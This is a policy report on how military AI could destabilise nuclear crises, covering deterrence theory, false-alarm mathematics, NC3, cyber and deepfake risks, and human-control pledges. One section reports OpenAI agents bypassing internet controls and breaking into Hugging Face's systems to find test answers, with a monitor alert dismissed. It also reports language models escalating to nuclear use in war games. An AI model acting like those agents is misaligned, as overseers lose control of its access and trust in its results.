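# Restraint, transparency and stability talks as ways to reduce the risk of AI-driven nuclear escalation

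## What crisis instability means

Crisis instability is analysts' term for a condition in which a crisis itself gives at least one side a reason to strike first or escalate quickly. Two nuclear-armed states in a serious confrontation may each have only minutes to judge what the other is doing, and must do so with incomplete information. If striking first would leave either side much better off than waiting, both have a reason to strike that has little to do with the original dispute. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because armed forces are adding it to the systems that detect attacks, find targets and advise commanders.

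Crisis stability is the opposite condition. In a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a volume from the US Army War College, nuclear-policy analyst James Acton defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability, which concerns the years between crises, holds when neither side wants to enlarge or improve its arsenal for fear that the other would gain from using nuclear weapons first in a later crisis. Together the two make up the narrow sense of "strategic stability", a phrase that governments also use for much vaguer things. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, still uses a similar two-part definition as its baseline.

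Deterrence is the broader idea that a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Two states can deter each other in ordinary times and still be unstable in a crisis. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that "balance of terror" can describe two situations. In the first, either side can destroy the other, while in the second, both can do so no matter who fires first. He compared the first to the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, and so rewarded the faster draw. In his sense, a balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

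Concern about crisis instability predates the term. In 1946 William Borden predicted that a nuclear war would be a duel between air bases, which a surprise attack might decide, while Bernard Brodie thought that retaliation would make any such victory worthless. Michael Gerson's chapter in the same volume shows that having the larger arsenal did little to reassure US officials. The United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 against 25 Soviet ones, yet the planning paper NSC-68 warned that two large arsenals might one day act as an incitement to war. Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known version of the argument in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which questioned the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides had made all-out war nearly obsolete.

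### Forces, warning and time

Whether a state would gain by striking first depends mostly on how much of its opponent's nuclear force would survive. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive a first strike and be able to use in retaliation. Submarines and mobile land-based missiles are the usual examples because they are hard to find. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Schelling concluded that weapons able to destroy missiles and bombers give their owner a reason to shoot first, while weapons that can only kill people do not. Total numbers are also misleading, since 200 bombers safe from attack, he wrote, may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of surviving. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, he recalled Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, telling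 senators that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union build invulnerable forces too. McNamara reasoned that Soviet leaders would contemplate an attack only if they thought themselves open to an American one.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to control its nuclear weapons. Missiles that survive an attack are useless if no order can reach them, so NC3 is itself a counterforce target. Parts of it also serve conventional war. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that American early-warning satellites, for example, detect non-nuclear as well as nuclear attacks.

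A state that doubts its forces could survive an attack may turn to launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons once sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This leaves little time to act. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to its target can take much less. Detecting the attack, assessing it and passing on orders use up part of that time. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time. Early American Atlas and Titan missiles could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, as Schelling recalled, and the United States abandoned them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, counts launch on warning among the less stable postures, along with pre-delegation, in which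 leaders authorise commanders in advance to fire.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive or frighten the enemy into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the state responsible does not expect it to cross its rival's threshold. Acton (2018) describes an American attack on Russian early-warning radars during a conventional war. The radars also track objects in space, so Washington might hit them to protect its satellites, and Moscow might mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls such strikes "incidental attacks", which target an opponent's conventional operations but also damage its nuclear command.

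Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. The best-known near miss occurred in 1983, when the Soviet Oko warning system falsely indicated an American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction. A Soviet launch in response to that alarm would have been accidental escalation.

Specialists disagree about how likely inadvertent nuclear escalation is, and much of the disagreement concerns second-strike forces. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that a conventional war with the United States could endanger China's retaliatory forces enough for Beijing to reasonably fear that Washington meant to disarm it. Limited nuclear use might then look like the least bad choice. Wu, in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, examines the survivability of China's forces and its nuclear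 command, control and communications (NC3) system, and judges the risk extremely low, provided both sides take precautions and show restraint in their planning and operations.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's 1958 RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* is the classic account of how fear alone might start a war. In its example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

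A stripped-down version shows the logic. A leader can strike now or wait. Striking first costs F, whatever the rival had in mind, since some of the rival's weapons will probably survive and come back. Waiting costs nothing if the rival holds off and S if the rival strikes. Let p be the chance, in the leader's own estimate, that the rival will strike. Waiting then costs p × S on average, so striking first looks better when

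p × S > F, or equivalently p > F/S.

Schelling's own formula is more general. It compares the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. In the simplified case, these losses are F and S − F, which gives the same threshold.

If a state would suffer harm F of 80 by striking first and harm S of 100 by being struck first, the threshold is F/S, or 0.8. A leader who thinks an attack is as likely as not will wait, because the expected harm is 50 from waiting and 80 from striking. If better tracking of mobile missiles then lets the state destroy more of the rival's force at the outset, cutting F to 40, the threshold drops to 0.4. The same leader now does better by striking, though neither the rival's intentions nor the leader's estimate of the odds has changed. The rival also has more to lose by waiting, so its S rises and its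 own threshold falls. If going first brought no advantage, F would equal S, the threshold would be 1, and no suspicion short of certainty would justify a first strike.

Manpreet Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, doubts that new technology can make a first strike safe, because an attacker can never be sure it has eliminated every means of retaliation. In the example, F stays high. She accepts, however, that a rival may move towards hair-trigger readiness merely because it perceives that such a strike is possible. Leaders base their calculations on the values they believe to be correct.

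Schelling asked whether fear of the other side's fear multiplies the danger of war. He found that with two calculating players, it adds nothing to the original risk of attack until that risk passes a threshold, above which war is certain. He scored peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, falling victim to one at −0.5 and simultaneous attack at 0, and he gave each player a known chance of attacking through irrationality or error. When that chance was 0.2 apiece, a policy of holding back was worth 0.64 to each player and attacking was worth 0.4, so both held back. At 0.8 apiece, holding back was worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attacked. On these scores, the threshold is 0.5.

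The spiral reappeared when Schelling added an imperfect warning system. Any such system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, guarding more strictly against one error means guarding less strictly against the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack accepts more false alarms, each of which might lead it to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival tends to do the same. Both would be safer if they waited for more certainty before responding, but neither can see how long the other would wait, so an agreement to do so is hard to enforce. Schelling therefore looked to steps that a rival can observe, such as reducing one's own ability to launch a surprise attack or paying to improve the other side's alert system. He also gave a warning that is still relevant, that some technical improvements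 in warning systems could leave both sides tolerating more false alarms than before.

The model is incomplete, since nobody can measure p and a leader has more than two options. Acton thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike. In a war against the United States, only Russia could come close to carrying out such a strike. He also lists factors that Cold War calculations left out because they were hard to quantify, including emotion, bad advice and poor communication.

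The concept of crisis instability also leaves out politics. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, another essay in the Texas National Security Review, finds little historical evidence that military technology drags unwilling states into war. Pearl Harbor followed a long confrontation that both governments knew might well end in fighting, and most historians now see the outbreak of war in 1914 as the result of deliberate political choices. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, likewise holds that truly inadvertent wars are rare. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, in Colby and Gerson's volume, conclude that arms control and similar measures cannot reliably increase stability because larger events easily overwhelm their effect.

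Acton defends Schelling by arguing that he never presented surprise attack as the main cause of war. Schelling claimed only that fear of such an attack might lead to war when relations were already close to breaking down. That narrower claim is easier to defend. The historical cases are mostly wars between states without nuclear weapons, whose leaders had days or weeks to decide, so they are only partly reassuring about a decision that must be made within a missile's flight time.

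A more important omission for policy is that governments sometimes want to use the danger, which the model assumes both sides would like to remove. A state that hopes to gain from a rival's fear has less reason to reduce it. In a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself advised that any nuclear use should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk.

### Responses that need no treaty

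In this example, a remedy could target capabilities, which determine F and S; beliefs about the rival, which determine p; or communication, which determines whether a mistaken p is corrected in time.

- Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to forgo or limit a capability without waiting for a rival to agree. It addresses capability: a state that gives up a means of disarming its rival raises its own F and lowers the rival's S, so both thresholds go up.
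- A transparency norm is a shared expectation that states disclose certain policies, practices or incidents. It addresses belief.
- An accountability norm is a shared expectation that named people or bodies answer for the testing, use and correction of a system. It addresses belief, and to some extent capability, since a state that has to answer for faults has more reason to fix them.
- A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. It addresses communication first and belief through it.
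- Stability talks are regular discussions between nuclear rivals about forces, doctrines and dangers, whether or not the two sides seek an agreement. They address belief in quiet periods and communication when a crisis comes.

A verified arms-control treaty legally binds its parties to agreed limits and lets each check that the others comply. Analysts judge it by the same incentives. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, asks how any such limit alters the temptation to attack, pre-empt, launch on warning or cheat. The five responses above do not combine legal limits with checking. A state can reverse its own restraint without breaking a promise to anyone, and it can choose what to disclose. Sethi concedes that the AI safeguards she proposes cannot be verified. She still recommends them, with some transparency, because she thinks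 formal agreements are unlikely while relations between the nuclear powers are this tense. A treaty would also face Schelling's enforcement problem, since inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can establish how long a government would wait before believing an alarm.

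## How AI could push a nuclear crisis out of control

No known nuclear near miss has involved modern AI, and no nuclear-armed state has published a full account of where its nuclear forces use it. Arguments about AI and crisis instability therefore combine past events, mostly outside nuclear systems, with reasoning about what might follow. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a study of Russian and Western ideas about deterrence, accepts that the subject involves some speculation because so little data exists on how AI affects real nuclear decisions. The evidence is much stronger for some pathways than for others. For example, false alarms of nuclear attack have occurred several times, but nobody has yet used AI to find an entire hidden missile force.

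### Where nuclear forces already use AI

The clearest public statement about US use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is second-hand. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research. Participants said that AI was already part of some NC3 components, which the summary does not identify. The summary lists eight kinds of possible use, from weapons research and predictive maintenance to early warning, target planning and advice to the president. Participants thought that research uses were less risky and that decision support could carry extreme risks. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping the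 technology subordinate to human authority.

The evidence from conventional operations is firmer. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that US forces used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The company xAI has also agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems. Military staff who rely on such tools in a conventional war would presumably still be using them if that war became a nuclear crisis.

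In Russia's case, most public discussion concerns Poseidon, which SIPRI describes as a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have described it as partly automatic, with a human crew in a bunker, and it predates modern machine learning. Neither example shows whether Russia uses AI in early warning or nuclear planning today, and Zatsepina, who studied Russian doctrine closely, makes no claim about it.

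China discloses very little. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning, with new early-warning satellites and radars. Chinese military writers also discuss AI in command at length. This suggests interest and a possible motive, but there is no good public evidence on whether China's NC3 uses AI.

### A false alarm that people believe

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches, and their operators have minutes to judge whether a signal is real. AI could help them sort the signals, but it could also make unfamiliar kinds of errors, or be right so often that operators stop questioning it. SIPRI notes that AI systems can be brittle, that adversaries can manipulate them, and that operators who depend on them may lose the skill to work without them. Experiments in other settings have found automation bias,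 the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. No public case shows automation bias in a nuclear warning centre, so applying the finding there is an inference, though a reasonable one.

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any given period is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and in a period without an attack it raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Over a million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. There would also be 999,900 quiet periods, about 1,000 of which would produce a false alarm. Of some 1,099 alarms, then, 99 would be real, or 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

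P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The million periods then produce about 100 false alarms and 99 correct ones. This is a large improvement and gives officers good reason to trust the system more, but about half of its alarms are still false.

Whether the overall danger falls depends on how much the crews' trust grows. If crews would have acted on 1 in 100 of the old system's 1,000 false alarms, they would have made 10 mistaken responses. If they act on 1 in 5 of the new system's 100, they will make 20. Crews would have to become ten times as likely to act on a false alarm to cancel the benefit of having fewer of them. That is a large increase, but a change from deep scepticism to routine acceptance could produce it.

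The leader's starting estimate of the danger matters as much as the quality of the machine:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after an alarm, 0.1% false-alarm rate | Chance after an alarm, 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

In a severe crisis, a leader who puts the odds of an attack at 1 in 100 will be 91% sure that an alarm from the original system is real. If fear has inflated that estimate, the alarm will seem far more reliable than it is. In the first-strike example above, the threshold for striking was 80%, or 40% with better tracking of the rival's missiles. An alarm that leaves the leader 50% sure of an attack would meet only the lower threshold. Better tracking could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even if the warning system stayed the same.

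All of these inputs are invented, because real false-alarm rates are secret and nobody can measure a detection rate for an event that has never happened. Zatsepina points out that governments have also kept many nuclear near misses secret, so a model trained on the public record would be missing an unknown number of cases, and its users might not realise it.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows how human judgment can help when a warning system is wrong. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Oko system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported the alarm as a malfunction. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, distrusted the new system and had no confirmation from ground radars. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Relations with Washington were very bad at the time, as a Soviet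 fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

The calculation can include Petrov's first reason. If only 1 real attack in 100 would open with five missiles, while a false alarm could easily look like that, the odds that the alarm is real fall about a hundredfold, taking the probability from 9% to about 0.1%. Engineers could write that rule into software, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

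The false alarm is well documented, but how close it came to causing a launch is unknown. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would then have had to act on it, perhaps after radar operators had reported seeing nothing. The common claim that one man stopped a nuclear war therefore goes further than the evidence.

### Less time to decide

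In the simplest case, AI gives leaders more time to decide, because it speeds up the assessment of a warning without making missiles faster. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and assessing the warning and sending orders take 15 minutes, leaders have 15 minutes to think. Software that cuts the assessment by five minutes gives them 20.

AI could reduce the time leaders have to deliberate in a nuclear crisis. Armed forces on both sides may use it to plan and strike faster in the conventional war, so that more happens before leaders can meet. Staff who receive recommendations in seconds may come to treat an hour's delay as a failure. AI may also warn of preparations for an attack well before any launch, giving leaders a choice about pre-emption that they would not otherwise have faced. Nobody has measured these effects in a nuclear crisis, so they are inferences from how organisations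 use faster tools.

One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels lets governments move slowly and with more restraint. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports that view. Many of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on the first day, but after several days of discussion he chose a naval blockade. The roundtable summary contrasts this slower diplomacy with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, which treats adopting AI as a race.

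### Tracking hidden missiles and submarines

AI might help an attacker search satellite images for mobile launchers, match those images with radar and radio signals, or detect a submarine's faint noise. As one side's tracking improves, its rival may disperse missiles, raise alert levels, give local commanders authority to fire, or adopt launch on warning. The first side may then read those precautions as preparations for an attack. According to the Federation's summary, this process ends in pressure to use weapons before an attacker can find and destroy them.

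Disarming a nuclear power would be very hard. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five would survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%. At 99% per launcher, that chance rises to about 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance of nuclear retaliation. Smaller forces are more vulnerable. With a 90% chance against each launcher, an attacker would destroy a force of ten about a third of the time, which is one reason the problem may be worse for North Korea than for Russia.

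Past efforts to find mobile missile launchers and submarines have had mixed results. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks in 1991, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any. The US Navy had considerable success tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War, long before modern AI.

A state hiding its nuclear forces can also use AI to plan movements around satellite passes, design decoys, generate misleading radio traffic and test its camouflage against image-recognition software. Submarines are especially hard to detect because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves and bends sound unpredictably, and no algorithm can recover a signal that a sensor never recorded. On present public evidence, the idea that AI could expose an entire submarine force is speculative. It is more plausible that AI could help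 find mobile missiles, because militaries already commonly use it for imagery analysis.

However, a state's fear of losing its retaliatory forces can be enough to start escalation. A state planning for the worst cannot know what its rival's sensors and software can do, and the rival will not reveal it. Talmadge argues that a conventional war could make China fear for its retaliatory forces, and the argument holds even if those forces are not close to being destroyed. For this reason, analysts have proposed that states forgo some of these sensing and software capabilities.

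### Cyber operations that reach NC3

Spying on a network and disabling it often begin with the same kind of intrusion. A state that discovers malicious code in a system used for nuclear command may not be able to tell whether the code is meant for spying or sabotage, and in a crisis it has reason to assume sabotage. AI may make such intrusions more common by helping attackers find weaknesses faster, and automated tools may spread into systems that their operators did not mean to target.

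Shared military systems make it easier to misread an attacker's intent. SIPRI gives the hypothetical example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may care only about the conventional war, but the target may respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack, which would be inadvertent escalation. SIPRI also considers attacks on the AI systems themselves, which could corrupt a threat assessment or disable a tool that commanders have come to depend on.

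Parts of this pathway have already occurred. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled modems on a commercial satellite network used by Ukrainian forces. It also cut remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, which shows that an attack on a space system can spread well beyond its apparent target. No government is publicly known to have mistaken a cyber operation for the start of a nuclear attack, and the later steps in the pathway are inferences.

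### Acts that nobody ordered

During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory by mistake, and Soviet fighters went up to intercept it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that such a plane might be taken for a nuclear bomber. An autonomous drone or vessel could cause the same kind of misunderstanding by entering a rival's waters, following a submarine too closely or firing on something it has misidentified. The rival would see the act without knowing that nobody had ordered it, and might doubt the owner's explanation.

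AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have already exceeded their orders in another field. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models, running with reduced safeguards, acted against the aims of their assigned tasks. They were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI attributed no malicious intent to them.

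The behaviour appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, CyberScoop reported, citing the company's technical account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

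This was a software test with weakened safeguards, and the agents controlled no weapons. It is good evidence that agents can pursue an assigned goal by unapproved means, and that people monitoring them can see a warning and misjudge it. Applying these findings to a military system in a nuclear crisis is speculative, because armed forces would test and restrict such a system differently.

### Fabricated speech and video

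Synthetic media could falsely show a leader giving an order, making an admission or issuing a threat. Fake recordings might provoke demands for retaliation before officials could disprove them. They could also lead a government to dismiss a genuine message as fake, which would be just as serious if the message was an offer to stop.

Fabricated text alone has already prompted a nuclear warning from a senior official. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. No crisis followed, and Israel's defence ministry said publicly that the story was false.

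During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, social media users shared a video in which a Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Fact-checkers concluded that someone had added a synthetic voice to footage of an earlier press conference. There is no good public evidence that the video affected a military decision in either country, and claims that it brought them closer to nuclear war are speculative. Governments can check a recording through intelligence services and direct contacts, but most of the public cannot, so a fake may be more likely to affect a crisis by angering people who then put pressure on their government.

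### Language models in simulated crises

Besides the effects it might have on the information and forces around a leader, AI could give more aggressive advice than human staff. The most widely reported evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

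Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the score the program gave each action.

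The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents, giving each action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

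Reports of the study usually give a figure of 95%, which Payne uses for two different things. He writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games, and elsewhere that at least some tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Both could be true, since each could have happened in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Axios reported the figure as nuclear use.

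The second claim may include games without a nuclear explosion. Payne defines tactical use as a score of at least 450, which is the score for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. But two higher scores, 850 and 950, are for threats against cities and preparations to attack them, with no weapon fired. If he counted every score of 450 or more, as his labels suggest, those actions alone could qualify a game. The figure also counts a game if either side crossed the threshold. Individually, the models crossed it in 64% (GPT-5.2), 79% (Gemini) and 86% (Claude) of the games they played.

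All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

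GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. This is close to an explicit statement of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with a large reward for going first.

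The study shows that these models will escalate under rules that reward escalation, and that a model which looks cautious in one setting may not be cautious in another. It does not show what a government would do, because real leaders have advisers, allies, voters and families, and they do not win by accumulating territory points. The models also made every decision themselves, which Payne says nobody proposes in reality. He is more concerned about their growing role in advising human strategists. He cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the work had not been peer-reviewed.

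A different test gave much lower figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose from five courses of action in 76 crisis scenarios, with real states as the decision-makers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and under 2% were actual use. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no score, so the two studies measure different things. The gap in results suggests that much of what Payne saw came from repeated competition and the rules of his game, although differences between the models could also have contributed.

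Inconsistent answers are perhaps more worrying for anyone using such a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times and got the same answer every time in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of these cases, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising some states than others, in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The researchers note that some of these differences between states may reflect real doctrine.

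An AI model's advice in a nuclear crisis may change with the language of the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis history and had them choose a move in a game where launching was always the winning one. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model whose view of nuclear war depends on wording, language or chance would be a poor adviser, even if it were more restrained on average than the humans around it.

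### The case that AI could make crises safer

The argument for AI starts from the failures of older warning systems. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded training data into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Officers found the errors within minutes by checking with the sensor sites. Software that constantly compared the displays with raw sensor data might have caught them sooner. Zatsepina cites several specialists who expect such benefits. One of them, Vincent Boulanin, suggests that advanced models could make threat detection more reliable and so prevent some of the kinds of technical failure seen in the past.

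Combining sensors could help more than improving any one of them, because different sensors can fail for different reasons. Reflected sunlight, for example, can mislead a satellite but not a radar. In the earlier example, a single alarm from the original system meant a 9% chance of attack. If a second system of the same quality worked in an entirely different way, and both raised an alarm, the chance would be about 99%. An alarm from only one would be very weak evidence. AI that combines such sources quickly could give leaders good reason to disbelieve a false alarm. However, the benefit depends on the sensors' errors being independent, and a single AI model that interprets both could make the same mistake with each.

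Stronger nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would also help. Leaders feel pressure to launch on warning partly because they fear an attack would destroy their ability to give orders. AI could reroute messages around damaged links, predict equipment failures and find software weaknesses before an enemy does. A leader who trusts that orders will still get through after an attack can wait until warheads have landed. In the first-strike model, this reduces the harm from being struck first and raises the threshold for striking. After its roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists recommended lower-risk uses of AI that included maintenance and finding cyber vulnerabilities.

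Zatsepina also cites proposals for simulations to train leaders for crises, tools to explore an adversary's motives and red lines, and help with verifying arms control. But she concludes that AI is more likely to destabilise deterrence. In her view, the stabilising scenarios depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, all of which are scarce between nuclear rivals.

That objection is stronger against some uses than others. Shared verification tools do need agreement, but a government can repair its own communications or remove faulty data from its own warning displays without anyone's trust, and its rival would benefit from the lower risk of a mistaken launch. The harder case is a capability that helps both to prevent a surprise attack and to carry one out. A government with better surveillance may be reassured that no attack is coming, but it may also learn where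 its rival's mobile missiles are. The rival cannot tell which use the government intends, and will probably plan for an attack on its missiles.

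## The promise that humans decide on nuclear use

Governments have come closer to agreeing that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to agreeing on any other limit on military AI. Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan have all backed some version of this limit. The differences between these versions matter because most of the dangers described above arise before the decision, while sensors, analysts and software are shaping what a leader believes.

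### What each text covers

The American promise began rather casually. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested an official statement that the government would not use AI that way. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with him and another former official, Pranay Vaddi, he recalls that Defense Department staff found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, commits the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. McGuire thinks this sentence got into the review partly because the Defense Department staff had bigger disputes to settle.

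In a June 2022 policy paper on military AI, Britain had already promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. That July, France, Britain and the United States gave members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a joint paper with wording close to the American review's. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the joint paper does not mention AI.

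The word "informing" accounts for most of what these texts cover. McGuire reads the policy narrowly. He says people misstate it as "no AI in NC3". In his view, AI will greatly help early warning, and only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. But judging whether a warning is real is surely critical to informing a president, so the plain wording requires a person to be involved there too. Neither text defines "critical" or specifies how much the person must do.

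| Date | Text | What humans must keep | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | French, British and US paper for the NPT conference | Control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint statement of policy |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for the same actions | National policy |
| February 2023 | First text of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI | As in July 2022 | Absent from the final text of November 2023 |
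| September 2024 | Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action | Control and involvement in nuclear decision-making | Non-binding; France, Pakistan, Britain and the US among its backers |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two readouts |
| December 2024 | US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in US law |
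| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole | Non-binding |
| November 2026 | US account of a Trump–Xi understanding | Involvement in military decisions and major operations | No Chinese confirmation of the military part |

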